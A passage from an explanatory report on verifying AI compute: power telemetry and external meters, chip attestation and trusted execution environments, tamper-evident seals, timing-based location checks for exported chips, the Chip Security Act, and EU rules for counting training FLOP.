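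Both instruments attach to the power cables of a plug-in card, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one such card. The largest clusters mostly use GPUs mounted directly on server boards, so a verifier would have to connect the instruments somewhere else.

A fast probe can also collect more information than the verifier needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical emissions to recover the structure and parameters of neural networks, so an operator has a better reason to refuse a fast probe than a once-a-second power reading. Sampling no faster than the classifier requires should reduce the risk, but their experiment did not measure how much private information the slower readings would still reveal.

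There is much less evidence for other sensors. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) suggests placing an antenna, a microphone or a thermal camera beside a rack. Operators could add these to existing data centres, and the readings would not pass through the monitored chips. However, the study measures only power and leaves the other sensors to future work. Electromagnetic sensing has the most support, since researchers have already used magnetic emissions to detect hidden cryptocurrency mining. Sound and heat are probably harder to use in a hall full of servers, because noise from neighbouring fans mixes and surfaces take time to warm up.

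| Instrument | What it reads | Readings per second | Accuracy | Cost | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVML | One GPU's power, temperature, clocks, memory and traffic | About 10 for current power | Steady power usually within 5% | No extra hardware | Operator |
| DCGM | Also tensor-core activity and traffic between GPUs | Up to 10 | Sampling error small over long periods | No extra hardware | Operator |
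| Kernel profiler | Detailed counts for each kernel | Not continuous | Suited to short samples | Work takes 13 to 54 times as long | Operator |
| Laboratory server meter | Power of the whole server | 10 | Within 10 W at 3 kW | Calibrated meter and wiring | Whoever installs it |
| Rack or panel meter | Combined power of many servers | 1 at Meta's site | Depends on the meter | Often already installed | Usually the operator |
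| PowerSensor3 | Power into one plug-in card | 20,000 | Within about 5 W per sensor | Under €100 in parts | Whoever installs it |
| Rogowski probe | Rapid changes in current | 10 million as used | Cannot give total energy | Probe, recorder and site access | Verifier, if it owns the probe |
| Antenna, microphone or thermal camera | Radio emissions, sound or heat | Depends on the sensor | Little evidence for this use | Sensors and site access | Verifier, if it owns the sensors |

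### Why control of the reading matters

NVML and DCGM are good enough for a cloud provider monitoring its tenants, but not for an outside verifier monitoring the provider, because the provider's own software reads the counters. The provider could make that software report invented figures or, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, replay a recording of permitted work while something else runs. A better classifier would not help, because its input data would be false.

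According to Rahman and Tajdari, the hardware would have to protect the values on their way from the sensor to the monitoring program and sign them together with a fresh random number, so that an old recording fails the check. The verifier also needs proof that the monitoring program is the approved one, since an operator could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that protected read paths and verifiable monitoring firmware of this kind did not yet exist.

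Ansari considers adapting counters that chips already have, such as the H100's counters for operations and memory accesses. This would be the cheapest approach, but Ansari judges it the weakest against a dishonest operator, because chipmakers designed the counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware. The sensor also needs protection. Yang and colleagues mention that hobbyists have altered the sensing circuit on graphics cards to get around the power limit. If an operator did the same, the chip would put a valid signature on a wrong reading.

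An external meter belonging to the verifier bypasses the operator's software, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that such a probe would need tamper protection, physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous regulatory presence on site.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation lets a remote verifier check a chip's identity and firmware without trusting the server that contains it. It usually works as follows:

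1. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip supplies measurements of its firmware. Each measurement is a hash, a short value calculated from the firmware's code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the code.
3. The chip puts the random number and the measurements into a report, and signs the report with a private key that should never leave the chip.
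4. The chip's certificate links the matching public key to the chipmaker. Another certificate vouches for that one, and so on up to a root certificate that the verifier already trusts.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the random number, and compares the measurements with the values for approved firmware.

In symbols, if $n$ is the random number and $m$ the measurements, the chip uses its private key $k$ to produce the signature

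$$s = \text{Sign}_k(n, m)$$

The verifier accepts the report if the chip's public key confirms $s$, $n$ is the number the verifier just sent, and $m$ matches an approved value. A recording of an earlier answer fails because it contains a different $n$. Altered firmware should fail because it produces a different $m$, provided the part of the chip that measures the firmware is intact.

Intel runs a commercial service, Trust Authority, that performs these checks for NVIDIA GPUs. The NVIDIA driver on the GPU's server supplies the evidence, and Intel's service forwards it to a verification service run by NVIDIA. NVIDIA's service returns a signed result, and Intel's service checks the signing certificate before passing the result to the customer. The evidence travels through software that the operator may control. This is acceptable because the operator cannot change a signed report without invalidating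 the signature, though the operator can still refuse to send one.

A successful attestation check shows little about the chip's work. The report doesn't identify the model or distinguish training from inference, and the approved firmware may contain a flaw. The report also doesn't show that the power sensor is accurate, and it would cover the power readings only if the chipmaker designed the firmware to sign them. The chip could be in another building, with the operator relaying messages between it and the verifier. The verifier also needs an inventory, because attestation doesn't reveal chips that the operator never presents.

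Attestation also requires trusting the chipmaker, which controls the root certificate and publishes the list of approved firmware. A domestic regulator might accept that, but in a treaty between rival countries, one side would probably object to relying on a company under the other's jurisdiction.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that prevents other software on the machine from reading or changing a program's data while it runs. Cloud customers use it to keep their data private from the provider. NVIDIA introduced a version for GPUs, called confidential computing, with the H100 generation. It extends the protection that Intel and AMD processors already offered, and customers can use it without changing their AI software. In one mode that NVIDIA documents, each protected virtual machine gets one GPU, and the data passing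 between them is encrypted.

A monitoring program could run inside such an environment, with attestation to show that it is the right program. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that some monitoring mechanisms might therefore need only new firmware or drivers, not a redesigned chip. The mechanisms they describe would report properties such as a job's size or running time, and an auditor could trust these reports without access to the model's parameters.

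Outsiders have trouble assessing how strong the protection is. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the system is proprietary and that detailed specifications are scarce. Physical access is a larger problem. Customers usually worry about malicious software or a dishonest administrator, but under a treaty, the suspected party may own the building and have years to work on the hardware.

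Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that in 2025 researchers demonstrated physical attacks on the kind of trusted execution environments that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA supply. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says such attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls them out of scope and says AMD plans no mitigations for that reason. This position is reasonable for a product sold to cloud customers, who can choose a provider that guards its buildings. But it means that a verifier cannot rely on these products alone if the operator is willing to tamper with the servers.

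### Seals, enclosures and inspections

The remaining option is to protect the hardware physically. A tamper-proof device would prevent any interference, while a tamper-evident one only has to show signs of it that an inspector can find, such as a broken seal. Some devices combine the two approaches by erasing their secret keys when someone opens the case.

O'Gara and colleagues want protection that could withstand well-funded attackers, potentially including governments. Ansari argues that protection needs only to reveal tampering, not make it impossible, as with the seals that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors put on nuclear material and equipment and later check. Ansari's argument is more convincing for a treaty, because a government with enough time and money can probably defeat any device in its possession. But this approach works only if inspectors can return and a broken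 seal has consequences.

A sealed enclosure can protect the monitored chip or only the meter. Ansari describes designs that enclose a chip with a second processor that checks its instructions and data. Ansari considers these designs easier to harden than security circuits spread across the chip. But the enclosure would be a single point of failure, and nobody has yet published how much the design would slow the chip. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

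Sealing only the meter seems more practical for now. Large training clusters need frequent repairs, and repairing a sealed server would mean breaking its seal for an innocent reason. A power meter on the cable feeding a rack rarely needs attention, and the verifier can own, calibrate and seal it without touching the GPUs. The verifier would also have to inspect the wiring, since the meter would miss any power delivered through a second cable that bypasses it.

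The time between inspections limits how long tampering can go unnoticed. With monthly visits, an operator could interfere with a meter the day after an inspection and run unrecorded work for about four weeks, which is long enough for some large training jobs. Cameras, or seals that send an alert when broken, would shorten that period, but they also need protection from the operator.

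## Checking which chips are where

An inspector can count the chips in a building, but the owner could ship them abroad the following week, and the next inspection might be months away. Export regulators have the same problem on a larger scale. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but someone in Malaysia or Singapore can buy chips legally and then send them to China. One proposed solution combines a register of who holds each chip with a remote check that can run every day.

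### From the register to the inspection

The procedure starts at the factory, where the chipmaker gives each chip a serial number and a private signing key, and enters the serial number and the matching public key in the register. Later entries add the owner and the site where the chip may operate. Keeping these up to date takes work because a chip may be sold several times before it reaches its user, and each sale is also an opportunity for smuggling. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user.

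To check a chip, the verifier sends it a fresh random number from a landmark server, a server at a known location, and times the reply. The chip signs the number with its private key, as in attestation, and sends it back. A valid signature shows which chip answered, and the time taken limits how far the chip can be from the server. The verifier then checks whether the chip's authorised site in the register is within that distance. If it isn't, or if the chip doesn't answer, an inspector visits.

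The usual warning sign will probably be a chip that doesn't respond, since a smuggler has no reason to connect a diverted chip to the landmark server. Without a register, nobody would know which chips should respond. But chips also stop responding when they break down or their owner switches them off. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, adds that timing reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. The paper suggests using timing as a first check and sending inspectors, or asking for a video inspection, when something looks wrong. If 300 of a site's 10,000 chips fail to respond, the inspector can ask to see those 300.

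### How a reply time limits distance

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space, or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. A signal that goes to a chip $d$ kilometres away and returns covers at least $2d$ kilometres. If $v$ is the signal's speed and $t$ is the round-trip time, then

$$t \ge \frac{2d}{v}, \quad \text{so} \quad d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

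For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

$$d \le \frac{200 \times 10}{2} = 1{,}000\ \text{km}$$

A dishonest owner can delay a chip's reply to make it seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem nearer, because the signal can't be made to travel faster and the chip can't prepare its answer before it receives the new random number. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fibre. Radio signals travel at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a verifier who wants to allow for radio links should take a 10-millisecond reply to mean only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres.

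The limit is usually much larger than the true distance, because cables take detours and the equipment along the way adds delays. If $L$ is the length of the cable route and $q$ is the time that network equipment and the chip's own signing take, then

$$t = \frac{2L}{v} + q$$

Suppose a chip is 500 kilometres from the server, the cable route is 800 kilometres long, and routers and signing take 2 milliseconds. The signal spends 8 milliseconds in the cable, so the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, and the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to that limit. Repeating the measurement and keeping the shortest time removes much of the delay from busy networks, but not the delay from the indirect cable route. The verifier could also subtract the chip's normal signing time, but only if nobody can make the chip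 sign faster.

Using several servers narrows the area where a chip could be. If two servers 1,500 kilometres apart both get replies within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of each. The circles of that radius around the two servers overlap in a lens 500 kilometres wide and about 1,300 kilometres long, which covers about 14% of either circle. A third server in another direction could reduce the area further.

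This is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but usually not one Malaysian data centre from another. Telling countries apart is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time taken to sign it, to rule out a chip in China.

The calculation also assumes that the private key is still inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, which would let a different device respond in the chip's place. They propose identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

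In some designs, the chip measures its distance from several servers. Those servers then have to prove their identity too, because a private data centre could otherwise imitate them, according to Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

### Timing checks, audits and company certifications

Satellite positioning would give a more exact location, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. CSET's September 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*, assessed timing and GPS alongside on-site, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and methods that infer location from a chip's network connections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timing and on-site inspections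 were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

CSET then compared the two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. This result comes from a cost model, not a field trial. It also concerns value for money, so it doesn't establish that timing checks would find most smuggled chips. Feldgoise says timing checks have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases.

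Cost estimates for timing checks vary widely. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100s used Google's existing cloud servers, so a verifier might not have to buy new ones. Even at the highest estimate, a system covering a million chips would cost only $12.50 per chip per year.

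Inspections cost more as the number of sites and visits grows, and people can deceive inspectors. US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with NVIDIA chips to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the alleged scheme involved using false paperwork and dummy server cases, and moving the real hardware away after inspections. An inspector could expose the dummies by making every chip sign a random number on the spot, but would have to repeat the check to detect chips removed later.

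A company certification is a statement by a chip owner or cloud provider that it can account for all its chips. It adds little cost if the company already keeps a good inventory, but the verifier has to trust the company's records.

| Method | Cost | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing check | Up to about $12.5 million a year for new servers | That a particular chip is within a certain distance | No information about chips that are offline |
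| On-site audit | Rises with the number of sites and visits | Which chips are in the building that day | Chips can leave afterwards |
| Company certification | Little beyond normal record-keeping | What the company's records contain | Depends on the company's honesty |

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data-centre GPUs introduced in December 2025, already does part of this work. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings such as power, temperature and errors to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change the server's settings. The agent's code is open source, so customers can check what it sends.

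The service also runs attestation on each GPU, daily or on request, but only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older H100 and H200 but doesn't offer attestation for them, although the H100 is capable of it. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's tracking software estimates a GPU's location from its telemetry and from network delays. According to Infobae, NVIDIA has confirmed to Reuters that the software can identify which country a chip is in.

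On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. They would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA had reportedly already required Southeast Asian firms to enrol if they wanted to become official cloud partners. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no timetable and did not explain how the audits would verify location. NVIDIA also hasn't disclosed any penalties for non-compliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

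NVIDIA says the service currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That isn't many more than the 83,000 at Meta's site, and about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, which includes other companies' chips. The new requirement should increase coverage, but the operator still installs and runs the agent, and a smuggler can leave a chip unenrolled. Fleet Intelligence would be much more useful against smuggling if NVIDIA compared the enrolled chips with its sales records and investigated those that were sold but not enrolled.

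### The Megaspeed investigation

The US investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore chip importer whose ownership C4ADS mapped, shows how hard it is to tell from trade records where chips went. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China*, the Financial Times obtained records of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary importing about $4.6 billion in goods from Aivres, a US-based server supplier, between December 2024 and December 2025. Investigators suspect that some advanced NVIDIA chips then went to China, but the import figure doesn't establish that any did.

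The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to review the allegations. It says it complies with export control laws and will cooperate with the US authorities.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and counted every GPU. Even an accurate count applies only to the time when NVIDIA made it. Bloomberg has reported finding Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to a former Megaspeed chief executive. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that the servers originally went to a customer in Malaysia but did not name the customer, so it is unclear whether Megaspeed ever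 owned them. A register of each change of owner could show whether it did, and daily timing checks would show roughly when the chips stopped responding from Malaysia.

Electricity supply is a cruder check. In April 2026, the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre ended Megaspeed's contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. At the 2.17 kilowatts per GPU estimated for Colossus 2, that capacity could run at most about 31,500 GB200 GPUs. If Megaspeed had imported more than that, investigators could ask where the others were running.

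Finding a chip on a network doesn't necessarily reveal its physical location. The Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 NVIDIA B300 chips, which US rules bar from export to China, on the network of state-owned China Telecom, but could not tell where they were. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*) that diversion was insignificant, at less than half a percent in recent court cases. But court cases cover only detected smuggling, and Epoch AI's median estimate of the total is more than twice what indictments and press investigations have revealed.

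### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks for AI chips that leave the United States. Members of Congress from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. It was still not law in early December, but lawmakers were trying to add it to the annual defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the proposed chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

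The Republican congressman Bill Huizenga proposed a version of the Act in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for exported data-centre chips. On-site audits, company certifications and timing checks would all qualify. The department could set different requirements for different regions and keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States, so the register would not help a foreign inspector verify American data centres.

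*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the proposed "periodic" audits because they wouldn't have to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date could move chips before the auditors arrive.

In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (May 2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that administering the Act would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, enough for about ten extra employees. It also expected the cost to companies of supplying information to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold for a major burden on business. But the Office doesn't count conditions for obtaining an export licence as part of that burden, so the estimate leaves out most of what companies might spend on the location checks themselves.

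The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, opposes the Act. In July 2025 it joined other industry groups in calling the tracking requirements burdensome and asking for a technical feasibility review first. In March 2026 it called them new, untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and former physicist, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. NVIDIA has not confirmed this. Independent experts interviewed for Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling* agreed with Foster that the necessary technology was readily available and that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of it.

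The Association is right that nobody has tested timing checks on a very large number of chips across many networks. A demonstration with H100s cannot show how often the checks would wrongly flag honest data centres. But calling location verification "infeasible" is hard to defend now that NVIDIA plans to require foreign cloud companies to verify their chips' locations with its software.

Another objection is that smugglers could defeat the checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, calls location technologies brittle. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware would be, but argues that a large data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This argument is weaker for a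 smuggler with a few dozen chips.

China's objections concern control of the chips. In 2025 its authorities questioned the security of NVIDIA's processors, and NVIDIA replied that they contained no backdoors or kill switches. Timing checks don't require a backdoor or a kill switch, because the chip only signs a number and the verifier gains no power to stop the chip. Tao Burga, of the Institute for Progress, told Semiconductor Engineering that location checks don't really create new ways to attack a chip, but that the ability to disable chips remotely could.

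The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. Huizenga's text says only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require one, which rules out a mandate but isn't clearly a ban. Either wording may fail to reassure foreign customers. Transformer reports the concern that compulsory tracking could drive some of them to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

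### Remote users

A chip can be where its export licence requires and still be used by someone in another country. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore. An American firm might be using it to provide cloud services, or a middleman linked to China might be using it, together with other chips, to train a model. The chip would pass the same location check in both cases.

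Some Chinese companies already rent NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them, according to a Reuters article in The Standard. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued remote access rules to stop companies from getting around export restrictions in this way. Martin (2026) explains in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rules took effect on 19 November, and NVIDIA says it is implementing them worldwide. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit authority to regulate renting computing power. It too was still a proposal in early December, and several lawmakers wanted to add it to the same defence bill.

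An export licence lets the department control a shipment, but a data centre's customers can change every day after the chips arrive. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA now expects non-Chinese customers to account for at least 51% of each cloud provider's sales. To check that, an auditor would need the provider's customer records and would have to find out whether any customers were acting for someone else.

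## Calculating how much computation was done

Knowing where a company's chips are and who rents them isn't enough to determine how much computation they did. That amount matters under the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The model's developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer with good records can estimate the total in one line of arithmetic, using information about either the model or the chips. An outsider who doesn't trust the records needs independent evidence, and the most obvious kind is the amount of electricity the chips used.

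### Counting from the model

In the forward pass, a language model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about 4 more: 2 to pass the error back to earlier parts of the model, and 2 to work out how the parameter itself should change. The total is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the training computation in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 25 trillion training tokens:

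$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives two adjustments. First, developers sometimes freeze part of a model while they train the rest. Each frozen parameter requires 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, because the chip never calculates a change to it. Second, for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, $N$ should be the number of parameters active for each token. If a model had a trillion parameters but used only 50 billion for each token, counting all of them would overstate its training computation twentyfold.

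The formula also leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the same text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and a detailed calculation gives $4.06 \times 10^{25}$, a difference of about 6%. The error can be larger for smaller models. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a longer formula for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on texts of 8,192 tokens and calculates 57.9 billion FLOP per token. The short formula gives 48.2 billion, or 17% less. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention at only about 2% of the total computation for a model that treated each document separately. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier and uses 6.

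### Counting from the chips

The other method multiplies the number of chips $n$ by the peak rate $H$ of each, the utilisation $U$ and the training time $t$ in seconds:

$$C = n \cdot H \cdot U \cdot t$$

Suppose 20,000 H100s, each with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Then

$$20{,}000 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.40 \times (7.776 \times 10^{6}) \approx 6.2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

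This is within 3% of the figure for the 400-billion-parameter model, so the two sets of records could describe the same training run. Erben and colleagues say the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers for an outsider to guess. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60% for language models. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama 3.1 reached 38% to 43% on H100s. That makes 40% a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster of that generation. The Beam model reached only 21% on newer B300 chips, and 18% when its developers included the slow periods after restarts.

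For a model near a legal threshold, the assumed utilisation can determine whether the model appears to cross it. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model that took about 250,000 GPU-hours, nearly all of them on A100s. Its developers measured an average utilisation of about 21% and calculated a total of $5.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 50% would get about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$. The two totals fall on either side of $10^{23}$, the EU's guideline figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose and so subject to any duties under this part of the Act.

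The peak rate also has to be the one the utilisation figure is based on. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* covers training with 4-bit numbers but expresses utilisation as a share of the chip's 16-bit peak. That is a sensible way to compare training speeds, but multiplying that percentage by the 4-bit peak would greatly overstate the computation, by almost ninefold on a Rubin GPU.

The two methods can also agree because they use the same calculation. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by $6N$ and dividing by the chips' combined peak rate. If they put that utilisation into the chip formula, the peak rate and the number of chips cancel out, and the answer is $6ND$ again. Comparing the methods is an independent check only if utilisation is measured another way, such as with the chips' activity counters.

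Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the chip method. It works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design and training data. But it can't separate two jobs sharing a GPU, or count work done on someone else's hardware, such as generating data bought from another company's model. If jobs in different number formats share a GPU, the researchers suggest using the peak rate of the smallest format, which would overstate the total. They would also accept averages in place of a log for every GPU, since in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs some piece of hardware fails about every half hour.

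### What the European Commission counts

Developers have to apply these methods under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect a week earlier delayed some rules for high-risk AI systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in force (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

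A developer may use either method, or a different one, if it documents its assumptions and the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. This margin covers most of the errors in the short formula, including the missing attention computation in the 8-billion-parameter model. But near the systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, an acceptable estimate could fall on the wrong side. The true figure could be just over the threshold if a developer reports $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or just under it if the developer reports $1.4 \times 10^{25}$.

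The European Commission also says the short formula is suitable when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's input. This test seems far too lenient. The 8-billion-parameter model passes it by a factor of more than ten million, yet attention accounts for about 22% of its operations.

Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format. A 4-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 32-bit one, although it needs much less time and energy. Erben and colleagues give some support for this rule by noting that, with the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained in 16-bit. The rule also means that a developer who switches to a smaller format can reach the threshold sooner on the same chips.

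For systemic risk, the relevant total is cumulative. It includes, as a general rule, all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before release. The Commission's guidance divides the main cases as follows:

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and adversarial safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
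| Training the models whose parameters the developer merged or started from | Training a parent model that the new model learns from through distillation |
| Any other computation that directly updates the parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the developer discards |
| | Recalculating intermediate results to save memory |

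Generating synthetic data, meaning training data that another model produces, can account for most of the total. The Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and says that all 100 count. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about $2N$ FLOP, and training on one takes $6N$. If the generating model is the same size as the new one and each sample has $T$ tokens, generation takes $100 \times 2NT = 200NT$ FLOP and training takes $10 \times 6NT = 60NT$, so more than three-quarters of the computation goes into generation. The same rule presumably covers the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. Generating these took about half the running time in the workloads that Gholipour and colleagues measured.

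Erben and colleagues had argued for leaving synthetic data out of the count, because developers can reuse it for other models and an auditor can rarely tell which model produced it. They acknowledged that the Act's preamble lists generating it among the activities to count. They also differ from the Commission on combined models. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of ten models that each took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, $10^{25}$, while the Commission's wording points to the sum, $10^{26}$. The Commission's rule is harder to exploit, because counting only the largest would let a developer lower the total by dividing a large training run among several smaller models and combining them at the end.

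Evaluations are exempt for a different reason. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that counting rules should not discourage developers from managing risks. A developer near the threshold might test less if tests counted toward it. Exempting safety training would be harder to justify because, as Erben and colleagues point out, it is often difficult to separate from training that improves a model's abilities.

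To save memory, a chip can discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If it recalculates all of them, it performs roughly 8 FLOP per parameter per token, while the developer correctly reports 6. This difference matters to anyone checking the reported figures against physical measurements, because an electricity meter registers the energy used for all 8 FLOP.

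### When the records may be false

None of these rules helps if the developer lies about what its chips were doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a company that claims to use 80% of its own data centre's computing for inference and 20% for training, but is using all of it to train one model. For the cluster of 20,000 H100s, that claim would reduce the reported figure from $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to $1.2 \times 10^{25}$. A company could also present the stages of one long training run as several unrelated runs. Ansari raises a similar problem with runs that developers spread across different reporting boundaries.

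The same paper proposes that chips keep their own log of operations. The log would also have to cover data from outside the cluster, because otherwise the results of an earlier job could re-enter as ordinary data and the computation that produced them would not be counted. A log for a million separate sources would take about 30 megabytes, so storage would not be a problem. But the log would need the same protection from the operator as the chip's other readings.

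A power meter can measure energy use without relying on data from the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines how to estimate computation from that measurement, by multiplying the energy the chips use over a period by the number of operations they perform per joule. The number of operations per joule is hard to determine because it depends on what the chips are doing.

### The energy cost of one operation

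Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power with a simple model:

$$P = rF + P_0$$

Here $P$ is the power in watts, $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy per operation in joules, and $P_0$ is the overhead, the power the chip uses whether or not it is calculating. A verifier who knew $r$ and $P_0$ could calculate $F$ from one meter reading.

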